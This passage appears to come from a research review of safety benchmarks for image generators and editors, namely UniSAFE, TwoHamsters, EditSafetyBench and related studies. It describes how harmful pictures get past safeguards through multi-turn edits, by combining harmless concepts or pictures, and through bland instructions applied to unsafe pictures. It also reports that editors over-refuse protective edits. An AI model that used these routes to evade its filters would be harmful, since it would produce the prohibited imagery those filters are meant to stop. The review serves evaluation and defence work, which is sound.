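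The differences between the open models give some further support to editing skill as an explanation. Not all open models have low four-turn attack success rates. Qwen-Image's rate is 53.9%, the same as Gemini-2.5's, and BAGEL's is 60%, higher than either commercial service's. But editing skill doesn't explain all the differences, because UniWorld-V1's rate is 36% even though it scores almost the same as BAGEL on a standard test of image editing (3.26 and 3.20).

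A direct test would give each model harmless requests with the same structure and count how many it completes. If a model completed only 20% of harmless four-turn edits, a harmful rate of 17% would mean that it fulfilled most of the harmful requests it was capable of fulfilling. If it completed 90% of the harmless ones, the same 17% would suggest that something in the model was blocking the harmful ones. Failure to carry out the task is the better explanation of the open models' results, but it isn't established, because UniSAFE doesn't report completion rates for comparable harmless requests.

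### What repeated edits do to a picture

Even a leading commercial model can lose the ability to follow simple instructions if an edit chain is long enough. Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Banana100* using Nano Banana Pro, a later Google model than the one in UniSAFE. They started from 13 high-quality pictures and fed each output back in as the next input for 100 steps per run, producing 28,000 pictures. In most runs they asked the model for an exact copy each time, and in the others they asked it to add an object, such as one more apple on a table.

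Small errors built up into noise, colour shifts and lost detail, which became obvious after roughly five to ten steps. In a grid of cartoon portraits, the model started simplifying the characters' four eye colours at the second step, and all the colour gradients had vanished within five. In one run of adding apples to a picture, the model stopped at seven. For three steps in a row, it correctly counted seven apples in its reasoning summary and confirmed a new total of eight, but the picture stayed the same. At the next step, it added a whole row.

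Tang and colleagues ran each step in a separate session, so the model received only the latest picture and the new instruction. UniSAFE's simplified chain of edits has the same structure. A chat product could in principle return to an earlier, cleaner picture in the conversation, but the pictures still deteriorated when the researchers added objects within a single session. Pictures from three other models, Nano Banana 2 Fast, FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen Image Edit, also deteriorated over 20 steps, in ways that differed by model.

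None of these edits was harmful, so Banana100 gives no attack success rate. It does suggest that UniSAFE's four-turn results can't simply be extended to ten or twenty turns. A longer conversation gives a user more chances to steer towards a harmful picture, but it may also leave the model less able to draw one. Nano Banana Pro's pictures didn't become obviously worse until just after the fourth turn, so this decay probably had a limited effect on the commercial models' scores in UniSAFE. It could dominate the results of a test with much longer conversations.

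An evaluator who wants to separate safe behaviour from broken pictures could not rely on most standard tools to screen out the broken ones automatically. Tang and colleagues tried 23 measures that score a picture's quality without comparing it to an original, and only two, RALI and VisualQuality-R1, consistently detected the damage. Both are based on large models that interpret images and text. On BRISQUE, a widely used measure where lower is better, a clean picture scored 34.1 and its noisy twentieth copy scored −9.8, so the damaged copy was rated as better.

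The generator's reasoning summaries first mentioned noise or visible damage at step 20 to 37 on average, depending on the starting picture, long after a person would have noticed. This delay and the imaginary eighth apple are reasons not to rely on a model's own account of whether it completed an edit.

### How far the results extend

The comparison of commercial and open models on composition includes only two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5, and three open ones, OmniGen2, Nexus-GEN and UniWorld-V1. With so few systems, the differences could come from the particular models as easily as from whether they are commercial or open. The four-turn comparison is somewhat stronger because it includes eight open models, but it still has only two commercial services.

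The paper gives the total number of models as 14 in one place and 15 in another. The difference doesn't affect the scores and seems to depend on whether Qwen-Image (image output) and Qwen2.5-VL (text output) count as one model or two.

Lee and colleagues also claim that more capable models are less safe. They report a correlation of 0.53 between the attack success rate on image tasks and performance on GenEval, which tests how accurately models draw what a prompt describes. They list only four models for this comparison, and the listed image rates average over different tasks. Show-o and Janus-Pro were scored on single prompts alone, while UniWorld-V1's average includes its much lower rates for composition and four turns. The listed rates give a correlation of −0.28, whereas single-prompt rates for all four models give about 0.53, so the reported figure appears to concern single prompts only.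 Four models are too few to support either number, and neither shows whether capability raises the risk from combined pictures or long conversations.

Attack success also varied by category in Lee and colleagues' breakdown of results for GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and OmniGen2. For image outputs, the average success rates were highest for non-graphic violence between people and for illicit or dangerous content. The models did better on sexual and disturbing content. A product's overall score can therefore depend heavily on which harms an evaluator includes, and UniSAFE's equal weighting of categories is one of several reasonable choices.

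All of UniSAFE's targets are harmful, so the benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal. Its written rules distinguish acceptable pictures from prohibited ones, but it has no matching set of acceptable requests. GPT-5's lower attack success rate comes largely from refusing more often, and UniSAFE can't show how many ordinary compositions or edits the same safeguards would block.

Both commercial services have also had successors since the tests, including OpenAI's Images 2.5 and 2.6, and no one appears to have published a repeat of UniSAFE's comparison on newer systems. Two other evaluations from 2026 address related questions. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* compares 16 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, in three groups: language models, models that read images and text, and unified multimodal models. It reports that safety has deteriorated in current unified models and that open ones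 lag behind proprietary systems. These results wouldn't confirm UniSAFE's, because they compare kinds of model, while UniSAFE compares ways of making the same request.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tests seven models, including two newer image generators, Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It organises its tests by language, vision–language and image generation, not by routes to a shared target. A replication of UniSAFE would need to test current services on the same 781 targets through all four routes, preferably with an indirectly worded single prompt and a set of harmless requests as controls.

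## The TwoHamsters study: harmless concepts that become harmful together

TwoHamsters tests whether models will combine two harmless concepts into a picture that breaks the rules, whereas UniSAFE starts with a harmful picture and varies the way a user asks for it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues published the first version, *TwoHamsters*, in April 2026 using only written prompts, and later expanded it as *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, which also tests models on supplied pictures. The text-to-image models that followed prompts best almost never avoided the harmful combination. When models worked from supplied pictures, roughly a quarter of the results that contained both concepts were harmless.

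### A formal definition of compositional harm

Let F be an ideal safety test, so that F(x) is true whenever x is acceptable under a given policy. Two concepts v₁ and v₂ form a harmful combination if

F(v₁) ∧ F(v₂) ∧ ¬F(v₁ ⊕ v₂)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means combining both concepts in one scene. In one of the paper's milder examples, a syringe and white powder each pass the test, but a picture of the two together suggests injecting drugs.

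The definition depends on the policy. A company that makes pictures for nursing textbooks could reasonably allow syringes with powder, so the pair wouldn't count under its policy.

The same idea applies to three or more concepts, and the expanded version gives examples made from several everyday objects. The benchmark uses pairs, which are more common and easier to assess.

### Building the pairs and prompts

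Zhang and colleagues based their categories on the policies of commercial image services. They then used language models with personas from different regions, cultures and beliefs to propose concept pairs, and a committee of experts chose 51. The expanded version sorts them into six categories.

| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
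| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

Some prompts came from existing datasets. For the rest, the language model Qwen-Flash wrote sets of three prompts, one combining both concepts and one for each concept alone. The single-concept prompts couldn't mention or imply the other concept. The risk in the combined prompt had to come from how the two concepts interacted, and a blocklist kept out openly violent or criminal words.

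This produced more than 100,000 candidates. The researchers removed near-duplicates, then generated a picture from each of the three prompts in a set. They kept the set only if the combined picture showed both concepts about as clearly as the separate pictures did. This step removes prompts that are too confusing to draw, but also favours combinations that at least one generator handles well, which may raise the failure rates of other models.

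Two reviewers then checked each sample independently, and this review removed about 5%. According to the expanded version, the authors did all the manual annotation themselves, so the labels reflect one research team's judgement.

The April version has about 17,500 prompts, of which roughly 5,800 ask for a harmful combination. The expanded version has about 20,000. (Its stated total is 20,073, but the parts it lists add up to 19,573.)

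### The judge and what it detects

The researchers trained their own judge model, MCCU-ViT, because existing classifiers did badly on these pictures. Two of its three parts detect the individual concepts, and the third detects whether the picture is unsafe. A picture counts as harmful only if all three results are positive, so a violent picture that lacks one of the two concepts doesn't count.

In the April version, the concept detectors were more than 98% accurate, but the safety part was only about 80%. The researchers therefore gave priority to the concept detectors. If both concepts clearly appeared, the software looked up the pair in the study's list of risks and labelled the picture accordingly. This raised accuracy to more than 99%, measured against the study's own labels.

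It also means the April judge mostly checked whether both things were in the picture, so a nurse mixing a powdered antibiotic could count as drug use. The method described in the expanded version combines the scores from all three parts and may rely less on whether both things are present.

### Three rates and why the condition matters

The expanded version reports three measures for prompts that ask for a harmful combination:

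- The unsafe alignment rate, A, is the share of prompts for which the picture shows both concepts.
- The defence rate, D, is the share of prompts that don't produce a harmful picture containing both concepts. It equals 100% minus the attack success rate.
- The conditional defence rate, C, counts only pictures in which both concepts appear, and is the share of those judged harmless.

They are related by

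D = (1 − A) + A × C

The first term, 1 − A, covers every case in which a concept is missing, for whatever reason, so a model can raise its defence rate by being bad at drawing the concepts.

Suppose a policy bans pictures of dogs in gardens that suggest the dog is trespassing, and a tester sends 100 requests for such pictures to each of two models. The weaker model often leaves out the dog.

| | Weak model | Capable model |
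|---|---|---|
| Pictures with both dog and garden | 40 | 95 |
| Of these, judged harmful | 36 | 76 |
| Unsafe alignment rate | 40% | 95% |
| Defence rate | 64% | 24% |
| Conditional defence rate | 10% | 20% |

The weak model appears far safer by defence rate, but when it draws both concepts, 90% of its pictures break the rule, compared with 80% for the capable model. The same problem complicated UniSAFE's comparison of open and commercial models. The conditional rate solves only part of it, because a model that draws both concepts but gets the relation between them wrong may also produce a picture that looks harmless.

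### Better models, lower defence rates

The expanded version covers 13 models. FLUX.1, an openly available text-to-image model, had an unsafe alignment rate of 99.35% and a defence rate of 1.57%, so it almost always drew what the prompt described, and the result was almost always harmful. By the formula above, its conditional defence rate was about 0.9%.

The April results cover ten text-to-image models. "Single-concept retention" is the share of images that correctly show a concept when the prompt asks for only that concept.

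| Model | Single-concept retention (%) | Defence rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.2 | 40.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.6 | 41.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 90.9 | 19.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 93.4 | 29.5 |
| SDXL | 95.9 | 16.6 |
| Playground 2.5 | 97.1 | 10.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 98.1 | 3.5 |
| PixArt-α | 98.1 | 11.3 |
| CogView4 | 98.4 | 3.3 |
| FLUX.1 | 99.6 | 0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a dilemma between following instructions and staying safe. The pattern doesn't show that older models had better safeguards. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew each concept independently at its single-concept rate, both would appear in about 80% of combined pictures. Missing concepts would then account for about 20 percentage points of its 41% defence rate, and probably more, because a combined prompt is harder to draw. The April judge also labelled most pictures with both concepts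 as harmful, so the defence rate in this table mostly measures how often models failed to draw both.

The researchers also argue that current safety training neglects socially complex harms, citing average defence rates of 8.8% for harassment and 21.9% for sexual content. Humiliation is a counterexample. This category mostly concerns insults to religious and cultural symbols and is as socially complex as harassment, yet it had the highest average defence rate in their table, at 23.6%. FLUX.1's defence rate did not exceed 2.2% in any category.

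Results also vary greatly between individual pairs. Models almost never avoided the combination of fire and Notre-Dame cathedral, while fire at a school was among the combinations they avoided most. So a defender can't infer much about one pair from a category average, or even from a pair that looks similar.

### Combining and editing supplied pictures

The expanded version's closest test of multi-image composition is fusion, in which a model combines two safe images. The conditional defence rate was 22.76% for OpenAI's GPT-image-2 and 24.72% for Qwen-Image, so about three-quarters of the pictures that contained both concepts were harmful. Conditional defence rates for image editing were similar, at 26.90% to 29.94% across three models.

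These rates are higher than those for comparable models working from text. Under the formula, the conditional rate can never exceed the defence rate, so the April results give an upper limit on the conditional rate, which that version didn't report.

| Request | Model | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | FLUX.1 | about 0.9% (calculated) |
| Text prompt | CogView4 | at most 3.3% |
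| Text prompt | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | at most 3.5% |
| Text prompt | Janus-Pro | at most 19.0% |
| Composition | GPT-image-2 | 22.76% |
| Composition | Qwen-Image | 24.72% |
| Editing | Three models | 26.90–29.94% |

In TwoHamsters, asking with pictures appears safer than asking with words, while UniSAFE found the opposite for composition in GPT-5. The results don't really conflict, because UniSAFE keeps the harmful target constant and TwoHamsters doesn't. The text prompts in TwoHamsters deliberately describe the interaction that makes the pair harmful, whereas a model given two separate pictures of harmless things may place them side by side without creating the harmful meaning. The models also differ, and the April judge was heavily biased towards labelling any picture with both concepts harmful.

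Refusals also make the comparison harder, because the conditional rate excludes them. If one service refused 80% of requests, another refused none, and every picture contained both concepts, both services could have a conditional rate of 25%. The second would then produce five times as many harmful pictures for the same number of requests. Anyone comparing products needs the refusal rate as well as the conditional rate.

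The composition results show that supplying two acceptable pictures often leads to an unacceptable one, even in recent models. They can't show whether the same target would have been easier or harder to reach through a single prompt. The study used only single-round requests, so it has no results for multi-turn editing.

### Existing filters and a detector trained on the pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing filters on a fifth of the April dataset. The table gives each filter's recall, the share of harmful examples it caught.

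| Filter | What it examines | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Picture | 0.0 |
| NSFW-I | Picture | 0.7 |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 18.6 |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 41.1 |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.7 |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 81.5 |

The text filter's high recall does not measure false alarms. The expanded version's figures imply that the filter wrongly flagged about 35% of acceptable prompts, which would make it unusable in most products.

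The picture filters did so badly partly because developers built several of them to find nudity or other explicit content, which these pictures mostly lack. The researchers also examined how CLIP represents the pictures. Many filters and generators use this model, which places related images and texts close together in a shared mathematical space. The harmful combinations lay between the clusters for their two harmless concepts and were closer to their own literal descriptions than to descriptions of the harm. A filter that looks for closeness to known harmful material would therefore tend to miss them.

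Detectors trained on suitable examples performed much better. MCCU-ViT, which the researchers adapted from MultiHeaded with small changes, caught 99.5% of the harmful test pictures, while the original caught 21.7%. A second detector, which also explains its decisions in words, caught 98.6%. The researchers conclude that existing filters lack suitable training data rather than capacity.

That conclusion holds for pairs the detector has already learned. The training and test pictures came from the same 51 pairs, so a detector could do well by memorising the pairs. To test this, three experts rated the danger of 500 TwoHamsters pictures and 500 from HarmfulCmb, an earlier dataset whose combinations were new to MCCU-ViT. The detector's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters but 0.49 on HarmfulCmb.

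The researchers interpret 0.49 as evidence that the detector learned something general. It is well above zero, but it corresponds to only about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings, which is too little for a safeguard that has to handle any request. In the April version, they describe MCCU-ViT as a tool for scoring the benchmark, not as a general filter, which seems right.

### Removing concepts from the model

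Concept erasure is awkward when both concepts are legitimate, because a model that can't draw syringes can't illustrate a vaccination campaign either.

The researchers tried nine methods on SDXL, including two that change only the instructions given to the model. They used only four pairs to limit computation. The table shows the defence rate for the unmodified model and four of the methods.

| Method | Sexual innuendo | Covert filming | Religious insult | Racist stereotype |
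|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SDXL | 11.0 | 32.4 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| ESD | 32.7 | 40.5 | 21.6 | 8.2 |
| UCE | 66.3 | 31.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| KSCU | 35.7 | 48.7 | 35.3 | 24.2 |
| COGFD | 14.4 | 36.9 | 16.4 | 74.2 |

No method worked well on all four pairs. UCE did best on the innuendo but was slightly worse than the unmodified model on two other pairs. COGFD, designed to erase combinations instead of single concepts, succeeded on only one. KSCU was the most consistent but never reached 50%.

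Effective erasure reduced the model's usefulness, but usually not by enough to count as the collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe. COGFD's success on the racist stereotype reduced single-concept retention from 99.2% to 95.7%, and KSCU's modest gain on the innuendo reduced it from 95.4% to 86.6%. The more serious limit is that someone must name a combination before a developer can erase it, so success on four listed pairs is weak evidence that a method will protect against unlisted ones.

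A newer approach tries to suppress the relation between concepts and leave the concepts themselves alone. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, use the example of a knife, which is harmless when a chef cuts vegetables and harmful when someone attacks a person. Their system keeps the original generator unchanged and adds a module that acts while the picture is forming:

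1. It divides the prompt into units such as people, objects and actions, and finds the part of the emerging picture that corresponds to each.
2. It links the units, giving a stronger link to those whose positions are closer together.
3. A small neural network gives each relation a suppression score from 0 to 1, using the other units as context.
4. If the average of the highest tenth of these scores passes a threshold, the module weakens the risky relations. Otherwise it leaves the picture alone.

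Training uses matched safe and unsafe descriptions applied to the same half-formed picture. If sᵤ is the average score for the unsafe interaction and sₛ the score for the safe one, part of the training penalty is max(0, m − sᵤ + sₛ). This part is zero only when the unsafe score is higher by at least the margin m, so the module can't succeed just by reacting to the knife.

Gong and colleagues report that their method had the lowest attack success rate in 10 of 12 text-to-image evaluations. For violence, the rate was a modest 11.4% lower, in relative terms, than that of the strongest competing method, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 17.7%. The method takes its units from the written prompt, so it would need changes to handle a concept that appears only in a photograph the user supplies.

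### The dispute over ambiguous combinations

Many of the 51 pairs have ordinary uses. TwoHamsters classifies playing cards with chips as illegal activity, but they could also illustrate a legal poker night. A meteor approaching Earth could appear on a film poster, and a picture of Notre-Dame burning could show a real event. The syringe and powder could illustrate medical training, since some injectable medicines come as powders. A system that blocked all these pairs would refuse many legitimate pictures.

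Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some cultural groups see a harmful meaning in a combination that others don't, and that a harmless combination can become offensive as slang and politics change. They doubt that anyone could build a filter that stays reliable everywhere. Using varied personas to suggest pairs broadens the list, but it doesn't settle whose interpretation should determine what a product blocks.

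The objection is weaker for some pairs than for others. Several pairs in the hate category reproduce long-standing racist comparisons, and a prompt written to bring out the insult leaves little doubt about its meaning. A model that complies with these prompts nearly every time has a real weakness. But a failure on the cards and chips pair may mean only that the model drew a card game. Because the overall scores mix both kinds of pair, they are better evidence that models fail to detect harmful associations than of how many dangerous pictures a product would make.

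The benchmark's two usefulness measures test whether a defended model can still draw each concept alone and whether it can still draw unrelated things, but not whether it can still draw acceptable pictures that contain both concepts. A defence that blocked every picture of a syringe with white powder, including the nurse's, could score perfectly on the defence rate and both usefulness measures.

*OVERT* (2025) more directly measures how often text-to-image models refuse acceptable requests. It has 4,600 acceptable prompts that appear risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, across nine categories, so testers can check whether a safer model also refuses more ordinary requests. A similar set for TwoHamsters would keep both concepts in the picture and change only how they interact.

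Researchers already train defences on matched examples like these. Gong and colleagues use matched safe and unsafe scenes, and *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, which concerns guards for sets of images, also begins with matched scenes. For models that answer in text, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) pairs each picture with two questions. One is harmful only when combined with the picture and gets a refusal, while the other is harmless and gets a helpful answer, so the model can't learn to refuse every question about that picture.

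Matched examples would reduce how many legitimate pictures a safeguard blocks, but they wouldn't help when the harm depends on how someone later uses the picture. A company would have to choose between blocking some legitimate pictures and allowing some harmful ones. Blocking a pair of concepts outright is hard to justify when most of its uses are ordinary. If 1% of requests for a pair are harmful, a complete block stops 99 legitimate pictures for each harmful one.

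## The EditSafetyBench study: whether deployed image editors judge the picture or only the text

EditSafetyBench covers the simplest case in which a safeguard has to assess two inputs together, one supplied picture and one written instruction. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in November to test whether deployed image editors consider the picture when deciding whether to accept a request. The editors from Google and OpenAI refused more than 80% of openly harmful instructions, but fewer than a quarter of harmless instructions applied to unsafe pictures. They also refused about a fifth of requests to blur or hide unsafe content.

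### The same nine instructions for every picture

The researchers drew 660 pictures from *UnsafeBench* by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), a set of 10,000 pictures with human safety labels. They chose 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures in each of 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public health and spam. Half the pictures in each group of 30 came from AI generators. For both Gemini and GPT, decisions on the AI-generated pictures and the others differed by less than two percentage points.

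Every picture goes with the same nine instructions, three for each kind of intent:

- Neutral instructions ask for better quality, adjusted brightness and contrast, or a tighter crop.
- Protective instructions, which the researchers call "risk-reducing", ask the editor to make the picture suitable for a general audience, obscure harmful content or blur private details.
- Unsafe-intent instructions ask the editor to add harmful content, or to make it more prominent or persuasive.

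That makes 5,940 requests per system. The instructions never mention what a particular picture shows, so any difference in how an editor treats the same instruction on safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures.

| Name in the study | Version | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | gemini-2.5-flash-image | Google's API |
| GPT | gpt-image-1-mini | OpenAI's Image API |
| Qwen API | qwen-image-edit-plus-2025-12-15 | Alibaba's API |
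| Qwen Local | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | The researchers' own hardware |

Qwen API is built on the same model as Qwen Local, so a comparison of the two shows what Alibaba's surrounding system adds.

### Separating the effect of the words from the effect of the picture

The researchers recorded whether each system allowed the request, refused it or returned an error. Qwen API never refused explicitly, but it returned persistent errors for some requests, so the study counts both refusals and errors as blocks. Qwen Local blocked no requests. The table gives the percentage of requests blocked.

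| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Safe | Protective | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Safe | Unsafe intent | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe | Protective | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

Let B(picture, instruction) be the block rate for one row. Starting from a neutral instruction on a safe picture, an evaluator can change either input and leave the other alone:

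effect of the words = B(safe, unsafe intent) − B(safe, neutral)

effect of the picture = B(unsafe, neutral) − B(safe, neutral)

Gemini and GPT both respond to the picture, but much less than to the wording. Harmful wording raises Gemini's block rate by 76.3 percentage points, and an unsafe picture raises it by 13.6. For GPT, the increases are 74.7 and 15.6 points.

Qwen API does the reverse. An unsafe picture adds 10.5 points, while harmful wording adds only 0.6. These figures suggest a picture filter that takes almost no account of the instruction, although Yang and colleagues describe the behaviour as a weaker version of the pattern above and suggest a basic text filter.

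A text filter and a separate picture filter could produce both effects, so an editor that responds to both inputs may not be judging them together. It would be a better sign of joint judgement if an editor treated neutral and protective instructions differently on the same unsafe picture. It might, for example, refuse to sharpen a violent picture but agree to blur the violence. On unsafe pictures, Gemini blocked 24.2% of neutral requests and 20.2% of protective ones, and GPT blocked 22.4% and 20.5%.

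Each of those rates comes from 990 requests. If the requests are treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference is a little under four points, so Gemini's difference is borderline and GPT's could be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't prove joint judgement, because a check on the finished picture alone would also block fewer protective edits, since a well-blurred picture contains less objectionable content.

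### What the mismatch means

The researchers use "text-vision safety mismatch" to mean that Gemini and GPT blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of unsafe-intent requests across safe and unsafe pictures, but only 24.2% and 22.4% of neutral requests on unsafe pictures. They also argue that the words override the picture. When the instruction had unsafe intent, using an unsafe picture instead of a safe one raised the block rate by only 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT.

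This is weak evidence for overriding, because harmful wording had already stopped most of the requests. If a separate picture filter caught the same share of the remaining requests as it did under neutral wording, it would add only about two points for Gemini and three for GPT. Given the sample size, the observed differences are too close to those figures to rule out two independent filters. The researchers also hold that an editor should refuse these instructions on any picture, so a small difference isn't a fault in itself.

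Their other argument uses scores from OpenAI's moderation model, an AI classifier for harmful text and images. Unsafe pictures with neutral instructions had a higher average score (0.195) than safe pictures with harmful instructions (0.113), yet Gemini and GPT blocked the second group far more often. But the score mostly reflects how much harmful content the classifier detects, and an explicit request to create harm is a good reason to refuse even if the picture is safe.

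According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the classifier assesses pictures only for violence, self-harm and sexual content. It gives pictures submitted without text a score of zero for hate and harassment. This also affected the choice of test pictures, because the researchers selected the unsafe pictures with the highest scores in each category. In the hate category, that method favours hateful pictures that also look violent or sexual, which aren't necessarily the most hateful.

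### Unsafe pictures accepted and protective edits refused

Gemini allowed 75.8% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures, and GPT allowed 77.6%. The researchers count these as failures but acknowledge that the right response is debatable. A newspaper may have a good reason to brighten a photograph of a war crime, but improving the quality of a hateful image could help it spread. The study's political category is broad enough to include politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and its health category includes people who are ill. A company could reasonably allow many edits to such pictures.

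The failure rate therefore depends on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of pictures, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the pictures the same and changed the rules, and found that existing image guards don't adapt well. An evaluator who wants to count neutral edits as errors first has to state the rule the product is supposed to enforce.

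Refusing a protective edit is more clearly a mistake. Gemini blocked 20.2% of these requests on unsafe pictures, GPT 20.5% and Qwen API 11.0%. A refusal prevents someone from using the editor to hide an injury or a victim's face before publishing a photograph, and the original remains just as harmful.

The study's headline measure of over-refusal makes this harder to see. The published rates, 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT, combine neutral and protective edits on safe pictures with protective edits on unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues sometimes describe them as rates for safe pictures alone, but the actual safe-picture rates work out to 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT.

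The correction matters for the study's follow-up test on 200 everyday photographs from MagicBrush, an image-editing dataset. Gemini blocked 3.6% of neutral and protective edits on these photographs, and GPT blocked 0.7%. These rates should be compared with 10.9% and 7.0% respectively, so the drop is smaller than published but still substantial. Both editors are evidently more cautious about harmless pictures with a risky theme, such as a safe picture from the violence category, than about everyday photographs.

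GPT also blocked 68.5% of harmful instructions on the everyday photographs, compared with 81.5% on the benchmark's safe pictures. Even those safe pictures have risky themes, so the main comparison may understate how much the picture matters. Both editors take some account of the picture, so "vision-blind" is too strong a description, but they don't reliably distinguish an edit that spreads harm from one that reduces it.

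### Sexual content accounts for much of the picture's effect

All three commercial editors responded most strongly to sexual pictures. The next table gives the percentage of requests they allowed in that category across all nine instructions.

| Sexual content | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pictures | 65.2 | 60.4 | 95.9 |
| Unsafe pictures | 24.4 | 14.8 | 38.1 |

This category accounts for about 48% of the overall difference between safe and unsafe pictures for Gemini, 43% for GPT and 52% for Qwen API. These shares can be calculated because the 11 categories are the same size. By contrast, GPT allowed slightly more edits on unsafe hate pictures than on safe ones (68.1% against 65.9%), a difference small enough to be chance.

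Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have had more than a decade to improve detectors for sexual images, and that the result shows filtering by picture is feasible. The result is less encouraging about whether editors can judge the picture and the request together. GPT allowed only 40 of the 270 requests on unsafe sexual pictures. Even if all 40 were protective, it must have blocked at least 50 of the 90 protective requests. In this category, the filter seems to depend mostly on the picture and little on the requested edit.

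Other evidence suggests that some picture checks work this way. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for protecting people's photographs from unwanted edits, relies on commercial editors refusing a flagged picture whatever the instruction. This is compatible with the EditSafetyBench results if the picture checks cover some kinds of content well and others poorly.

The companies' written policies don't explain the differences between categories. The researchers read OpenAI's policy as explicitly prohibiting political content and Google's as not addressing it. Yet GPT allowed 70.4% of requests on unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed only 34.8%. GPT's figure is close to the 66.7% it would have allowed if it had refused every unsafe-intent instruction and nothing else. Gemini's figure means it blocked at least 48% of neutral and protective edits in this category. These rates are rough estimates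 because each is based on only 30 pictures.

### Decisions, outputs and versions

The study records whether an editor accepted a request, and nobody judged the resulting pictures. Gemini allowed 12.7% of unsafe-intent requests on unsafe pictures, but this isn't an attack success rate, because an editor that accepts a harmful instruction may still return a harmless picture. UniSAFE's editing requests, which are worded more innocently, succeeded far more often (51.6%) with the same Google image model. This fits the idea that the editor relies heavily on wording, although the two benchmarks use different pictures and targets.

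The study also does not separate blocks made before generation from blocks made after it, a distinction that OpenAI and Google Cloud can now report to developers. If most blocks on unsafe pictures came from the output check, the input checks would be even less sensitive to the picture than they appear in the table.

The results apply to particular model versions and settings. The researchers used each company's defaults. In the Gemini API, the adjustable safety filters are off by default, according to Google's *Safety settings*, but protections against core harms such as child endangerment always stay on. The researchers also sent requests directly to OpenAI's image model, without the chat model that handles conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to shut down the tested model on December 1, 2026, and Google released a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, in October. OpenAI's combined analysis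 of pictures and prompts in Images 2.5 is meant to address this kind of gap, but the study didn't test it. Repeating the benchmark would be fairly cheap, since the original runs cost about $65 for GPT and $232 for Gemini.

### Extending the test to several pictures or turns

Every request in EditSafetyBench has one picture and one turn. The results still give reason to expect that the tested versions of Gemini and GPT will have trouble when the instruction is bland and the risk is in the pictures, as is often the case when a user asks to combine pictures or make a small change late in a conversation. Combining pictures can also get past the protection that worked best in the study, a filter for sexual pictures, because each supplied picture may be acceptable alone.

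The study does not show how large the effect is, because it provides no information about whether systems examine two pictures together, keep track of the conversation or catch the result with an output check.

An experiment on composition could use the same logic as the climbing-frame and pylon example. The tester would choose two versions of each of two pictures so that only one of the four combinations is harmful, then send all four with the same instruction. A system that judges the pictures together should block the harmful combination more often than separate checks on each picture would predict. For multi-turn editing, the tester would change only the earlier messages, keeping the current picture and latest instruction the same. A consistent difference in the block rate would show that the safeguard uses the history.

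Both experiments would also need judgements of the finished pictures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the block rate from 20% to 25%, a tester would need about 1,100 independent requests in each condition, slightly more than the 990 in each row of EditSafetyBench.

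## Two benchmarks of models that read several images or long dialogues and answer in text

MIR-SafetyBench and MTMCS-Bench, both from January 2026, test models that read pictures and answer in text. MIR-SafetyBench uses requests spread over several pictures. MTMCS-Bench uses conversations, and includes an experiment that changes only the earlier messages. Most of the models often gave harmful answers when the danger lay in a combination of pictures or built up over several turns, although the best commercial models did so far less often.

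These results are relevant to image generators because many image products use similar models to interpret the user's request. ChatGPT's chat model rewrites requests for the image model, and the open editor Qwen-Image-Edit uses a vision–language model for semantic guidance, as Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *MTMCS-Bench*. A model that misses the harm in a request may pass the request on to the image generator.

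The evidence is indirect, because a model that refuses in text may not refuse when the output is a picture. In UniSAFE, GPT-5 produced harmful output much more often on image tasks than on text tasks, although the targets differed. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares the same pairs of pictures and questions with and without tools, and its title indicates that models that refuse in chat may not refuse when they use tools. ChatGPT's chat model also calls its image generator as a tool, but the comparison doesn't test image generation.

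### Nine relations between pictures

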